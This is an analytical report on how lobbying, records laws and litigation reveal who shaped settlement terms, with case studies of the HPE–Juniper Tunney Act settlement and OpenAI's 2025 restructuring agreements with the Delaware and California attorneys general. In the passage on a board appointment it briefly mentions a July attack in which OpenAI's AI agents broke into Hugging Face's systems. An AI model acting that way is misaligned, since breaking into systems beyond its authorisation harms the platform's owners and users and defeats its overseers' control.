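The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires paid lobbyists to register with Congress and report every quarter. Each report names the client, the specific issues, the lobbyists, and the houses of Congress and federal agencies they contacted (2 U.S.C. § 1604(b)). It has no entry for the client's position on those issues. If a developer and a campaign group both report lobbying the Commerce Department about "testing of AI models", one may have asked for mandatory tests and the other for none.

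The Act also leaves out much of the lobbying that matters most for settlements. Under section 1602, a message to an official about a lawsuit or enforcement investigation is not a "lobbying contact" if the official's agency is in charge of the case. A consultant can therefore press the FTC's commissioners about a consent order without reporting it. The Act covers only federal officials, so it doesn't require anyone to report lobbying a state attorney general. The enforcement exception doesn't cover messages to an agency with no part in the case, such as an intelligence agency that a company asks to speak on its behalf.

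A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one contact for a client and spend at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who phones a cabinet secretary twice a year is unlikely to meet that threshold, and the reports list only the agencies that registered lobbyists contacted. When a trade association lobbies, the law treats the association, not its members, as the client.

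Lobbying reports cover federal policy, so they are more useful for tracing influence on voluntary pledges than on settlements. Six company executives signed the White House Accord in September 2026, and reports for that quarter were due by 20 October. They can show that a company's lobbyists contacted the White House about AI in the months before the signing, but not which company suggested which sentence.

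Lobbying reports are free to search online, and the U.S. Code sets a civil fine of up to $200,000 for knowingly breaking the rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, asks a sample of lobbyists for documents that support the sums, names, agencies and issue codes in their reports, but an auditor could confirm every figure without learning what the client wanted. Official guidance recommends that lobbyists keep records of income or expenses for at least six years, according to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*.

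Public comments on a proposed FTC consent order record requests in writing, with names and dates. But comments come after the terms are proposed, so they can explain only later changes. The FTC's comment rule doesn't require the company to list its contacts with the agency, or the agency to list the terms it turned down.

### Information requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), section 552 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency may withhold records that fall under one of nine exemptions. Three of them often apply to settlements:

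- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information.
- Exemption 5 covers memos within and between agencies, including the drafts and advice that officials exchange before a decision. For this kind of deliberative material it expires after 25 years.
- Exemption 7(A) covers law enforcement records whose release could interfere with enforcement proceedings.

In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 did not protect letters that Native American tribes had sent to the department to argue for their own interests. Letters to an agency from campaign groups and trade associations are similar, so an investigator should request those letters before requesting the agency's memos about them. The agency may still withhold the letters under Exemption 7(A) while a case is open. Section 21(f) of the FTC Act also protects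 material that a company provides in an investigation, whether in response to a formal demand or voluntarily in place of one.

FOIA doesn't cover the president's closest advisers, as the Supreme Court held in 1980, so it is a poor tool for tracing a pledge that White House staff drafted. But some of the correspondence may also be in the files of the Commerce Department or another agency that FOIA does cover.

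States have their own public records laws. California's Public Records Act, in section 7923.600 of the Government Code, lets the attorney general's office withhold records of its investigations and of complaints made to it. The office could decline to release a campaign group's complaint about an AI developer even though the group can publish it itself. Delaware's law exempts investigatory files compiled for law enforcement. Someone tracing influence can learn very little from a refusal under either law, because an office may refuse whether or not the letters it received had any effect.

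### Records in the European Union

The EU's Transparency Register is similar to the US lobbying reports but broader. Under a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, interest groups list their clients, their estimated annual lobbying costs and the EU policies they are trying to influence. Groups must register before they can meet commissioners. The Commission also publishes the date and subject of meetings that commissioners, their personal staff and senior officials hold with interest groups, and since 2025 it has done so for other managers' meetings.

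As in the US, registrants don't have to state what they asked for. Submissions in formal legal or administrative procedures don't count as lobbying, so if the Commission opens a case against a developer under the AI Act, arguments made in that case will not appear in the register.

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU institutions 15 working days, with a possible extension, to answer requests for documents. Article 4 lets them refuse if release would harm commercial interests or investigations, or seriously harm their own decision-making. In each case, they must still release the document if there is an overriding public interest. FOIA's exemptions 4, 5 and 7(A) have no such public-interest test. The meetings list supplies the date and name needed for a precise request.

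### What a lawsuit can reach

Parties to a lawsuit can demand each other's documents and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. It can reach former officials, as well as emails between a company and its advisers, which information requests can't obtain because the company is not a public body. Much of what the parties obtain stays private unless someone files it with the court, and even then a party can ask the judge to seal it. Lawyers may also withhold privileged documents, but they usually have to list them in a log with dates and participants, which can show that a meeting happened even if its contents stay secret.

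Settlements normally cut discovery short, but for one kind of settlement, a federal law allows inquiry to continue after the parties have agreed.

### The Tunney Act

In 1971 the Justice Department settled its challenge to the conglomerate ITT's purchase of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company. At a Senate hearing the next year, ITT faced accusations that it had offered to help finance the Republican convention in exchange. Senator John Tunney responded with a bill to expose such deals, and Congress passed it in 1974. It applies to every consent judgment that the federal government proposes in a civil antitrust case. The procedure, in section 16 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, runs as follows:

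1. The Justice Department files the proposed judgment with the court and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 60 days before it takes effect. It must release any documents that it considered decisive.
2. With the proposal it files a competitive impact statement, which explains the deal and describes the alternatives that the department "actually considered". It also runs summaries in newspapers.
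3. Within ten days of the filing, the company must describe every written or oral communication that anyone made on its behalf to any federal officer or employee "concerning or relevant to" the proposal.
4. The department takes written comments for 60 days, then publishes a response and files it with the court.
5. Before the judge enters the judgment, the company certifies that its list of contacts is complete, as far as it knows or reasonably should know.
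6. The judge decides whether the judgment is in the public interest. The judge may hear witnesses or let outsiders join the case, but does not have to.

Step 3 has a large exception for communications between the company's lawyers in the case and the attorney general or Justice Department staff, as long as no one else from the company takes part. The Act therefore reveals contacts by lobbyists and executives, but a company that makes all its requests through those lawyers need not disclose any of them. Step 2 partly makes up for this, since a rejected term should still appear among the alternatives. No other record described here has to include either rejected terms or the company's contacts with every part of the government.

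### The Hewlett Packard Enterprise settlement

The Act's biggest recent test began in January 2025, when the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Both companies sold wireless networks to large organisations, and together with Cisco, the market leader, they held over 70 percent of the US market. The case did not concern AI safety, though one of the final terms covered Juniper's AI software for managing networks. This report counts HPE's lobbyists as part of HPE, so the case shows how well the records expose lobbying, not how an outside party shaped a term.

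The account below comes mostly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). Judge Casey Pitts wrote that the government and HPE did not "meaningfully contest" the detailed narrative that a group of states had assembled.

HPE hired three people to lobby for the purchase. William Levi had been chief of staff to the attorney general in Donald Trump's first term and had recommended candidates for senior Justice Department posts in the second. Mike Davis was a friend of Gail Slater, the head of the department's Antitrust Division, and had at first praised the lawsuit on X. Arthur Schwartz reportedly had ties to the vice president and the director of the CIA. On 30 April, Davis, Levi and two people from HPE met one of Slater's deputies at a private club in Washington.

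Most of the division's officials thought HPE's proposals inadequate because they left the merged company's market share untouched. The two sides exchanged these drafts:

| Date in 2025 | Proposed by | Business to sell | Juniper's AI source code | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | HPE | None | License it to another firm | US investment and jobs |
| 16 May | Antitrust Division | Juniper's campus and branch networks, and its Mist unit | Goes with Mist | |
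| 4 June | HPE | Instant On, a small HPE business | License it | |
| 10 June | Antitrust Division | As on 16 May | Sell it, and HPE may seek a licence back | |
| 26 June | HPE | None | License it | No price rises above inflation for a year |
| 27 June, 4:54 a.m. | HPE | Instant On | License it | Price promise with a $70 million penalty, and US investment |
| 27 June, final | Both | Instant On | License it | None |

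The final terms broadly match HPE's 4 June offer. Roger Alford, another of Slater's deputies, testified that a colleague had told HPE on 5 June that selling Instant On alone was inadequate, to say the least. HPE says the division saw the offer as an improvement but was not ready to agree. The government's own expert estimated Instant On's market share at about 0.1 percent.

Between those two dates, HPE had bypassed the division and discussed the case with the department's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle, who passed the talks to Stanley Woodward, the acting associate attorney general. Woodward and HPE reached a deal within days, less than two weeks before the trial. Alford and a colleague lost their jobs the following month, and Slater resigned in February 2026. Alford also testified that Slater had told him Davis had threatened to destroy her job if she did not approve a settlement. His account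 of that phone call is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the dated drafts.

HPE's list of contacts, filed on 7 July 2025, named Levi and Davis and gave the dates of five meetings with Justice Department officials. It left out Schwartz, although he had spoken with Mizelle and Woodward, and he and HPE's chief operating officer had met the deputy director of the CIA and a senior Pentagon official. The competitive impact statement was also incomplete. It gave a full trial as the only alternative the department had considered, and did not mention the larger sales that department staff had proposed or the price promise that the department had removed hours earlier.

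HPE had written the first draft of that statement. Its chief operating officer emailed the draft to Woodward at 7:08 p.m. on 27 June and acknowledged that the department typically prepares the document. An official later testified that the department's only significant change was removing the price promise. Together, the email and testimony meet the standard for documented drafting, the strongest level on the evidence scale. The claim that there were no alternatives to a trial may well have come from HPE's draft.

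In public comments, members of Congress, 20 attorneys general, former Antitrust Division staff and advocacy groups objected to the deal or to how the parties had made it. The department and HPE then amended the judgment, and the judge wrote that they did so in response to the comments. The amendments gave the software licensee an option to extend related contracts and removed a limit on how many Juniper employees it could hire away. The two main terms did not change, so the comments seem to have affected mainly the details.

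In October 2025 twelve states and the District of Columbia asked to join the case, and the judge allowed them to join only to review the settlement. He let them investigate how the parties had reached it where that was relevant to whether its terms were adequate. Discovery lasted nearly three months and included numerous depositions, according to Gibson Dunn, HPE's law firm. The drafts in the table, the email with the draft statement and the evidence about Schwartz became public this way.

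On 12 August 2026 Judge Pitts approved the settlement, although he found that HPE and the department had each broken the Act's disclosure rules. He said the Act covers anything relevant to the settlement, rejecting HPE's argument that its contacts with national security officials weren't about it. He also found nothing in the text to support the department's argument that an alternative counts only if both sides were ready to accept it. But he concluded that the breaches had done no harm in the end, because the states had uncovered the missing information.

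The judge also ruled that he could not reject a settlement only because of how the parties had reached it. He had to compare it with what would happen if he refused to approve it, and the government could then lose at trial or drop the case without his permission. The merged company would have about 27 percent of the market, below the 30 percent at which courts generally presume a merger illegal, although the increase in concentration was well above the threshold in the government's guidelines. He thought a weak remedy was better than none, and the states could still sue HPE themselves.

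Boursorama's *Un juge américain valide le rachat de Juniper par HPE*, an AFP report, quoted an HPE spokesperson saying that no further action was required over the breaches. An Antitrust Division official called the states' challenge a politically motivated charade. In the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026), legal experts asked whether the law had become a dead letter. The law looks weak as a means of blocking settlements, and the ruling gives companies little reason to file a full list of contacts, since HPE faced no consequences for its incomplete one beyond the states' investigation.

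Once the states had joined, though, the process established who proposed each term and when, but not why Woodward accepted the terms that the division had turned down. The department's log of privileged emails gives only general descriptions of its internal discussions. Litigation risk could explain the decision without any lobbying, and the division's staff may have recommended against suing in the first place. The lobbyists' effect on the outcome is therefore plausible but unproven, even though these records are far better than those any AI safety agreement is likely to leave.

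### Agreements with fewer records

No law like the Tunney Act applies to the agreements that matter most for AI safety. The FTC must take comments on a consent order, but no one has to list the contacts behind it. A federal court that approves a consumer protection settlement can ask how the parties negotiated it, but the Tunney Act doesn't require them to tell the public. The Act doesn't cover state settlements either, so the attorneys general who exposed HPE's contacts don't have to disclose how they negotiate their own settlements with companies. They usually negotiate in confidence, and states that work together on a case typically agree to keep shared material private.

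A memorandum of understanding reached without a lawsuit leaves even less of a public record. California's attorney general did not have to sue OpenAI to obtain the 2025 memorandum, so the agreement produced no discovery and no court file. A voluntary pledge has no docket, the official list of filings where drafts and objections would appear. Companies can circulate drafts by email for weeks, and the public sees only the finished text. Because campaigners often publish their letters and companies generally don't, the missing records hide the companies' requests more than the campaigners'.

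### Tracing an unexplained clause

An investigator tracing a clause's origin would do best to start with the records that are easiest to get, because they supply the names and dates needed to get the slower ones.

1. Search for earlier versions of the wording in the company's announcements, in statutes and in older settlements. The dates may rule some parties out at once.
2. Read everything that the law made the parties publish, including the court docket, the Federal Register notice and any comments. In a federal antitrust case, compare the company's list of contacts with news reports. A trade publication named Schwartz about two weeks after HPE had filed a list without him.
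3. Check lobbying reports and official meeting lists for the months before the signing, and write down the names, agencies and dates.
4. Ask the outside parties for their letters and drafts. Campaign groups will often share them, and a refusal costs nothing.
5. File information requests that name the correspondents and dates from the earlier steps. Ask first for letters from outsiders, which exemption 5 is less likely to protect, and send requests to every agency that may hold a copy.
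6. Look for lawsuits that involve the same people, even on another subject, and read the exhibits and depositions. Then approach former officials, who may talk more freely than serving ones.

The second and third steps will often turn up nothing for a clause in a state memorandum. The investigator then has to rely on whatever the outside parties will share and on an information request that the attorney general's office may lawfully refuse.

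## Who shaped the conditions on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring?

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 its board created a company under the charity's control to raise money. Investors' returns were capped, and any profit above the cap would go to the charity. By the end of 2024 OpenAI wanted to replace this arrangement with ordinary shares. Because state attorneys general supervise charities, it had to satisfy two of them: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

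The conditions set by the Delaware and California attorneys general are easier to trace than most because campaigners published dated requests, OpenAI announced two versions of its plan, and both offices published their final terms. Those documents don't include the drafts the lawyers exchanged in between.

### From the first plan to the signed terms

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The PBC would "run and control" OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work in health care, education and science. Jennings had begun reviewing the idea in October, after news of it came out. Three days after the announcement her office filed a brief in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder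 who ran the rival developer xAI.

Two campaigns with different aims opposed the plan. The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of charities, foundations and labour groups. On 29 January 2025 the coalition asked Bonta for immediate legal action to protect the nonprofit's assets, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reports that on 9 April about 60 members filed a formal petition, which obliged his office to respond.

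The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) called on Bonta to investigate, sue to halt the restructuring, value the charity's assets at no less than $97.4 billion, and move them to charities fully independent of OpenAI. The figure came from a takeover bid by Musk and other investors. The model was the conversion of nonprofit health providers into for-profit companies in the 1990s, when California regulators made sure that the proceeds went to independent foundations. Fred Blackwell, who heads the San Francisco Foundation, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the coalition behind the petition did not oppose such conversions in general.

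The other campaign, Not For Private Gain, wanted OpenAI's own nonprofit to stay in charge. In an open letter dated 17 April, Not For Private Gain (2025) urged both attorneys general to stop the restructuring and preserve these safeguards:

1. OpenAI's leaders owe a legal duty to the mission.
2. Every other goal, including profit and winning the race to AGI, comes second.
3. The attorneys general, among others, can enforce that duty.
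4. Investors' profits stay capped.
5. OpenAI keeps the "stop-and-assist" promise in its Charter, a statement of its principles. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it.
6. AGI, once built, belongs to the nonprofit or a similar body.

The letter's signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, along with former OpenAI employees. Fortune reported that the group published the letter on 23 April and also sent it to OpenAI's nonprofit board.

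Twelve days later, on 5 May, OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that both campaigns had attacked. The nonprofit would control the new PBC, but the caps on profits would go. Neither campaign was satisfied. Blackwell said that OpenAI should hand its charitable assets to a separate public trust, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*. On 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that "control" might mean little more than a large shareholder's votes. It asked for a duty to put the mission first in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. It also asked for the nonprofit's board to have the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives or, failing that, for another enforcement system as strong as that of the attorneys general.

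OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta on 15 May, answering the coalition's petition. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), they said the petitioners had misunderstood the plan. The nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. They rejected the request to move the assets, and wrote that the petitioners' legal positions echoed those of competitors who stood to gain from OpenAI's downfall. (OpenAI later subpoenaed some of its critics, a dispute that belongs to the section on improper influence.)

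OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October, and the two sides signed the memorandum of understanding (MOU) on 27 October. The next day Jennings issued Delaware's statement of no objection, on much the same terms. Not For Private Gain's notes match 17 paragraphs of that statement with paragraphs of the MOU. The passage on directors' duties is identical except that Delaware writes "the PBC directors" and California "the PBC Board". The two offices had coordinated their reviews, so a term that appears in both documents counts as only one piece of evidence about its origin.

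### The requests beside the results

In November 2025 Not For Private Gain published a comparison of OpenAI's old structure, the December plan and the outcome on eight points. It judged the outcome better than the December plan on at least six. The group chose the points and judged the results itself, but readers can check most of the entries against the published terms.

The campaigners look less successful if the deal is compared with the structure OpenAI already had. Under that structure, the mission came before profit in everything, the nonprofit managed the business directly, and the nonprofit was to govern AGI. The deal narrowed the first two provisions and ended the third. The April letter had asked the attorneys general to keep that structure, so it is a reasonable baseline. The December plan is a reasonable baseline only if it would otherwise have gone through, but both attorneys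 general were already looking into it.

The group also counted 20 concessions, several of which restate duties or practices OpenAI already had, such as its directors' fiduciary duties under Delaware law. The table compares the main requests with the outcome and rates the link between them on the four-step scale, from documented drafting (1) to claim only (4).

| Term | What campaigners had asked for | What the final terms contain | Step |
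|---|---|---|---|
| Mission first | A duty above all other interests, in the PBC's certificate | The same duty, but only for safety and security | 2, for the narrower duty |
| Power to halt a release | No request for this power, but a mission duty that states can enforce | The existing power, now in agreements with two states | None for the power, 2 for enforceability |
| Nonprofit's power over directors | Keep control of the business, and be able to fire directors and executives | Sole power to appoint directors, shared power to remove them | 2 for control, 3 for removal |
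| Charter | Keep the stop-and-assist promise | The PBC publishes the Charter as its principles | 2 |
| Notice to attorneys general | Continued state oversight | 21 days' notice of major changes, and regular meetings | 2 for oversight, none for the notice period |
| Nonprofit's stake | At least $97.4 billion, in independent charities | About $130 billion, or 26 percent, in OpenAI's own nonprofit | 4 |
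| Governance of AGI | AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not included | Refused |

The campaigners have their strongest claim to having shaped the mission-first condition. In its May letter, Not For Private Gain explained that the nonprofit's votes alone would not protect the mission and that only a change to the directors' duty would. A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' money, the interests of people the company affects, and its public benefit. If the nonprofit disliked the result, it could fire the directors, but their successors would owe the same duty and might have to make the same choice.

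Three days after that letter, OpenAI's lawyers still presented the balancing duty as part of the plan, because it would make the company accountable to investors. The final certificate requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. The claim reaches step 2 because the request is dated, OpenAI's later position lacked the term, and the final text includes it.

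However, campaigners got only part of what they requested, because the duty is limited to safety and security. They had not asked for that limit, and the group regretted that it leaves out decisions such as lobbying. The clause also does not seem to borrow the group's legal drafting. The May letter cited section 102(b)(1) of Delaware's corporation law as the basis for such a provision, while clause 8 of the MOU uses section 141(a).

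**The power to halt a release.** OpenAI had announced a similar power to halt releases before either campaign wrote to the attorneys general, and neither of Not For Private Gain's letters asked for one. The deal added protection for this power. Clause 9 requires a contract between the PBC and the nonprofit that gives the Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over safety matters, with a copy to the attorney general. Clause 11 requires advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain's April letter had asked for a mission duty that the states could enforce, so the group reaches step 2 for the added protection. It has called the nonprofit's approval rights the most important change from the December plan, but has not claimed to have invented them.

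**Power over directors.** The December plan gave the nonprofit no control, the April letter asked for nonprofit control, and the May plan restored it. This sequence is step 2, although another explanation, discussed below, is nearly as good.

The power to remove directors is harder to credit to Not For Private Gain, which asked for it on 12 May. OpenAI's lawyers described the power to Bonta on 15 May, and three days is a short time to change a 13-page letter from two law firms. Before 12 May, press reports had said only that OpenAI hadn't decided. No earlier version clearly lacked the power, so the request stays at step 3. The group didn't get a power to fire executives. The shareholders' limited power to remove directors also dilutes the nonprofit's own. The group had asked for powers that nobody could dilute, but clause 2 lasts only as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares,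 which its board may give up.

**The Charter** is the only term for which an official's comment on the bargaining is public. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office telling the *Financial Times* that the Charter was important to the office and "one of the key concessions that we got". The comment shows that Delaware wanted this term and that OpenAI gave something up by agreeing to it, but not whether Delaware had thought of it before the April letter.

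Clause 4 of the MOU is weaker than the word "concession" suggests. It requires the PBC to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use", but it refers to the version on OpenAI's website and attaches no copy. By Not For Private Gain's own account, the stop-and-assist promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which does not include it.

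OpenAI must give California 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a cut in the nonprofit's special rights, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of the state. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet with the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available quarterly.

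Campaigners had asked for continued oversight in general, but an attorney general needs little prompting to want to keep the office's powers. The details look like the work of the state's lawyers, since the notice clause relies on an existing California regulation. The condition about headquarters appears in neither campaign's list of requests and serves California's economic interests. Several opening paragraphs of the MOU praise OpenAI's contribution to the state, and one says OpenAI "is excited" to deepen its commitment there, which reads like the company's drafting.

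Neither the MOU nor Jennings's list of commitments gives a figure for the nonprofit's stake. Clause 22 says only that Bonta relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. In January 2025, press reports put the stake under discussion at about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent of OpenAI depending on the valuation used. The final stake was 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant (a right to more shares) whose size OpenAI has not disclosed.

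The nonprofit's final stake is worth a third more than the coalition's minimum of $97.4 billion, but it is a smaller share of OpenAI. That minimum was about 32 percent of the $300 billion at which reports valued the company when the coalition wrote its petition. The coalition also wanted the money to be controlled independently, but it stayed with OpenAI's own nonprofit. No document links the petition to the final number, and the January figure comes from a press report, not a draft.

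Not For Private Gain asked for AGI to belong to the nonprofit and for the profit caps to stay, and got neither. It also asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring, but the MOU has no such term. According to the group, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI and no longer do, though Fortune (2025) reported that its rights to confidential research methods still end in 2030 or when someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first. The group thought nonprofit governance of AGI would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

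### What the campaigners' rivals for credit can explain

The biggest reversal came on 5 May, when OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and several parties have claimed or received credit. The Delaware Department of Justice credited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. EyesOnOpenAI said that it was one of the driving forces behind California's investigation and that the investigation had led to OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the board had acted after deliberating, consulting civic leaders and engaging with the offices of both attorneys general.

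OpenAI's account is somewhat credible because Bonta knew what his own office had told the company. It doesn't show how much the campaigners mattered, because "civic leaders" could mean them or the advisers OpenAI had recently recruited to guide its charitable work. The lawyers use the phrase for both groups elsewhere in the letter.

#### The attorneys general's own duties

Both officials had a legal reason to act even without a campaign. As Delaware's attorney general, Jennings represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, and California law gives Bonta primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. Jennings opened her review 16 weeks before the coalition's January letter, so the letter can't have prompted it.

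Jennings's office says she aimed from the start to put the safety mission above the PBC's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and get the nonprofit fair treatment in money and access to technology. These aims cover most of what Not For Private Gain later obtained. But the office published this account on the day it announced the deal, and it had an interest in looking consistent and independent. The announcement thanks Bonta and doesn't name any campaign group. The brief Jennings filed in December 2024 would be a better test of her early aims because it predates both campaigns' letters.

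Still, her office's account is plausible, and it probably explains why there were conditions on control and the mission. It explains the form of the mission-first clause less well, because an office could have pursued the same aim through stronger voting rights, as OpenAI's May plan did. Not For Private Gain had argued in detail for changing the directors' duty, although Delaware's lawyers and outside counsel could have reached the same view by reading the statute.

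#### Musk

Tong reports in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Bonta's office declined on 15 April to join the suit, saying it did not see how it served the state's public interest. The suit and the takeover bid mattered in ways other than winning California's support.

Musk's bid put a public price on the nonprofit's assets, which the coalition then used as its minimum. On 17 February, two months before Not For Private Gain's first letter, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to defend against a hostile bid. So OpenAI may have wanted the nonprofit to have strong votes to keep Musk out, and later presented them to Bonta as a safeguard for the public. Not For Private Gain cites the report in a footnote. If the report is right, the campaigners didn't originate the idea of giving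 the nonprofit voting control, although they may have made it harder for OpenAI to drop it.

The lawsuit also brought out information. Not For Private Gain's April letter quotes one of OpenAI's court filings on what its investors had demanded.

#### Investors

In that filing, OpenAI said that investors had insisted on conditions. If OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure, some could withhold money they had promised and others could reclaim what they had invested, with interest. On 15 May its lawyers told Bonta that the investments it had secured depended on changes to its structure soon.

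*What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a critical commentary, treats this as an admission that nonprofit oversight had put investors off, but the lawyers' wording is narrower. They blamed a structure that didn't offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Not For Private Gain had made a similar distinction in April, arguing that simplifying the shares didn't require ending nonprofit control.

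The final deal fits that distinction closely. Investors got ordinary shares without caps, and the nonprofit kept part of its control. The investors' request reaches step 2 because OpenAI described it in a court filing while the caps were still in place, and the caps were then removed. The evidence is second-hand, and OpenAI had reason to stress the pressure because it was trying to justify the restructuring. But the investors' request is the best explanation on record for the terms the campaigners lost.

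An objection from either state could have delayed the deal, and delay put money at risk. That gave both attorneys general more bargaining power, whatever they asked for, and helps explain why OpenAI accepted the terms they won.

#### Child safety

Clause 12 commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". Teenagers don't appear in either campaign's main requests. Jennings's announcement doesn't mention them either, although her statement probably contains the same commitment, because its numbering has a gap where that clause would be. The most likely source is the officials' own concern about chatbots and children. The clause specifies no measures and only requires OpenAI to continue existing efforts, so it can't have been much of a concession. The concern may have made both offices more willing to insist on safety terms in general, but OpenAI had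 conceded nonprofit control by May, and nothing in the published terms ties the rest of the deal to children.

### Objections to the deal and its first year

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit did try once, in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned after nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed him. That episode supports Weissman's conclusion better than his stated reason does. Public Citizen had objected to the whole approach, and its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the two attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

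Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, and it listed weaknesses that concern the safety terms directly:

- At the time of the deal, all but one of the directors sat on both boards, so the people who were supposed to check the PBC also ran it.
- The PBC's board decides for itself which of its directors count as independent.
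- Part of the safety committee's remit rests on the unpublished board resolution of 2024.
- The nonprofit receives extra shares if the PBC's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed when the committee is deciding on a release.

In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI sent Bonta a letter asking him to reopen the deal, drawing on evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a review of whether the board structure prevented conflicts of interest. One of its leaders, Orson Aguilar, said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta.

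That accusation matters legally because Bonta's promise not to object, in clause 22, depends on OpenAI not having omitted material facts. If the coalition could prove the omission, he would have grounds to act. Clause 23 also preserves both sides' rights in other disputes, so the MOU does not protect OpenAI from cases like those that attorneys general brought over ChatGPT in October 2026 (see the next section).

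According to a story on ArcaMax, the coalition wrote in a letter about a different subject that OpenAI executives' shareholdings in Cerebras, which does business with OpenAI, were "evidence of self-dealing". It argued that the holdings should have triggered OpenAI's disclosure policy. Clause 16 requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but doesn't define them, so whether a policy complies is open to dispute.

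In October 2026, a year after the agreement, critics published an *OpenAI Report Card*. The coalition probably produced it, since the text refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as "our" letter. The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements on board governance but not their intent. Its factual claims are partly accurate.

According to the report card, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026. He and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, are the only two of that board's 11 members who don't also sit on the PBC's board. The report card describes the appointment as a last-minute move, about six weeks before the deadline. The deal closed on 28 October 2025 and allowed a year, so OpenAI met the deadline with seven weeks left.

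The appointment may not satisfy California's version of the requirement, although the report card assumes it does. Delaware's announcement calls for two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano is the second. Clause 14 of the MOU says that "at least one current NFP director", apart from the committee's chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means at the time of signing, a new director doesn't count, and one of the existing directors should have left the PBC's board. The advocates have read the clause more loosely, and Not For Private Gain had itself hoped for a new director with relevant expertise. Christiano's appointment met that request ten months after the group made it, but OpenAI was also under pressure over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The report card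 attributes the timing to that pressure.

Two other charges need correcting. According to the report card's summary, OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but the fuller account spreads those closures over roughly two years, so some must have come before the deal. The report card also claims that the MOU requires the nonprofit to staff and fund the safety committee properly, but no clause requires this. Clause 13 gives the nonprofit a right to reasonable resources and staff from the PBC to support its mission, and the nonprofit's own board makes the final decision on what it needs. Not For Private Gain had said it would watch for a well-resourced committee in the year after the deal.

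## Whose demands reach settlements with government enforcers?

California obtained its 2025 memorandum from OpenAI without suing, but most settlements with enforcers start with an accusation. Influence on those settlements is easier to trace because the agency publishes a complaint as well as the final terms, and an investigator can compare both with what outsiders had asked for.

An outsider's demand usually reaches a settlement after the agency turns a complaint or test report into its own allegations, which then lead to a term governing the company's conduct. For example, a privacy group might tell the FTC that an app shares data it had promised to protect. FTC staff investigate, decide which of the group's claims they can support, and draft a complaint. They give the draft to the company before settling, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* against Rytr, the AI writing service.

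Settlement terms can go further than the allegations. The FTC (2011) said in an online question-and-answer session that "fencing in" lets it address privacy concerns beyond the specific facts of a complaint. An outsider who gets one allegation into a complaint may therefore end up with terms that nobody outside the agency requested.

### Google Buzz

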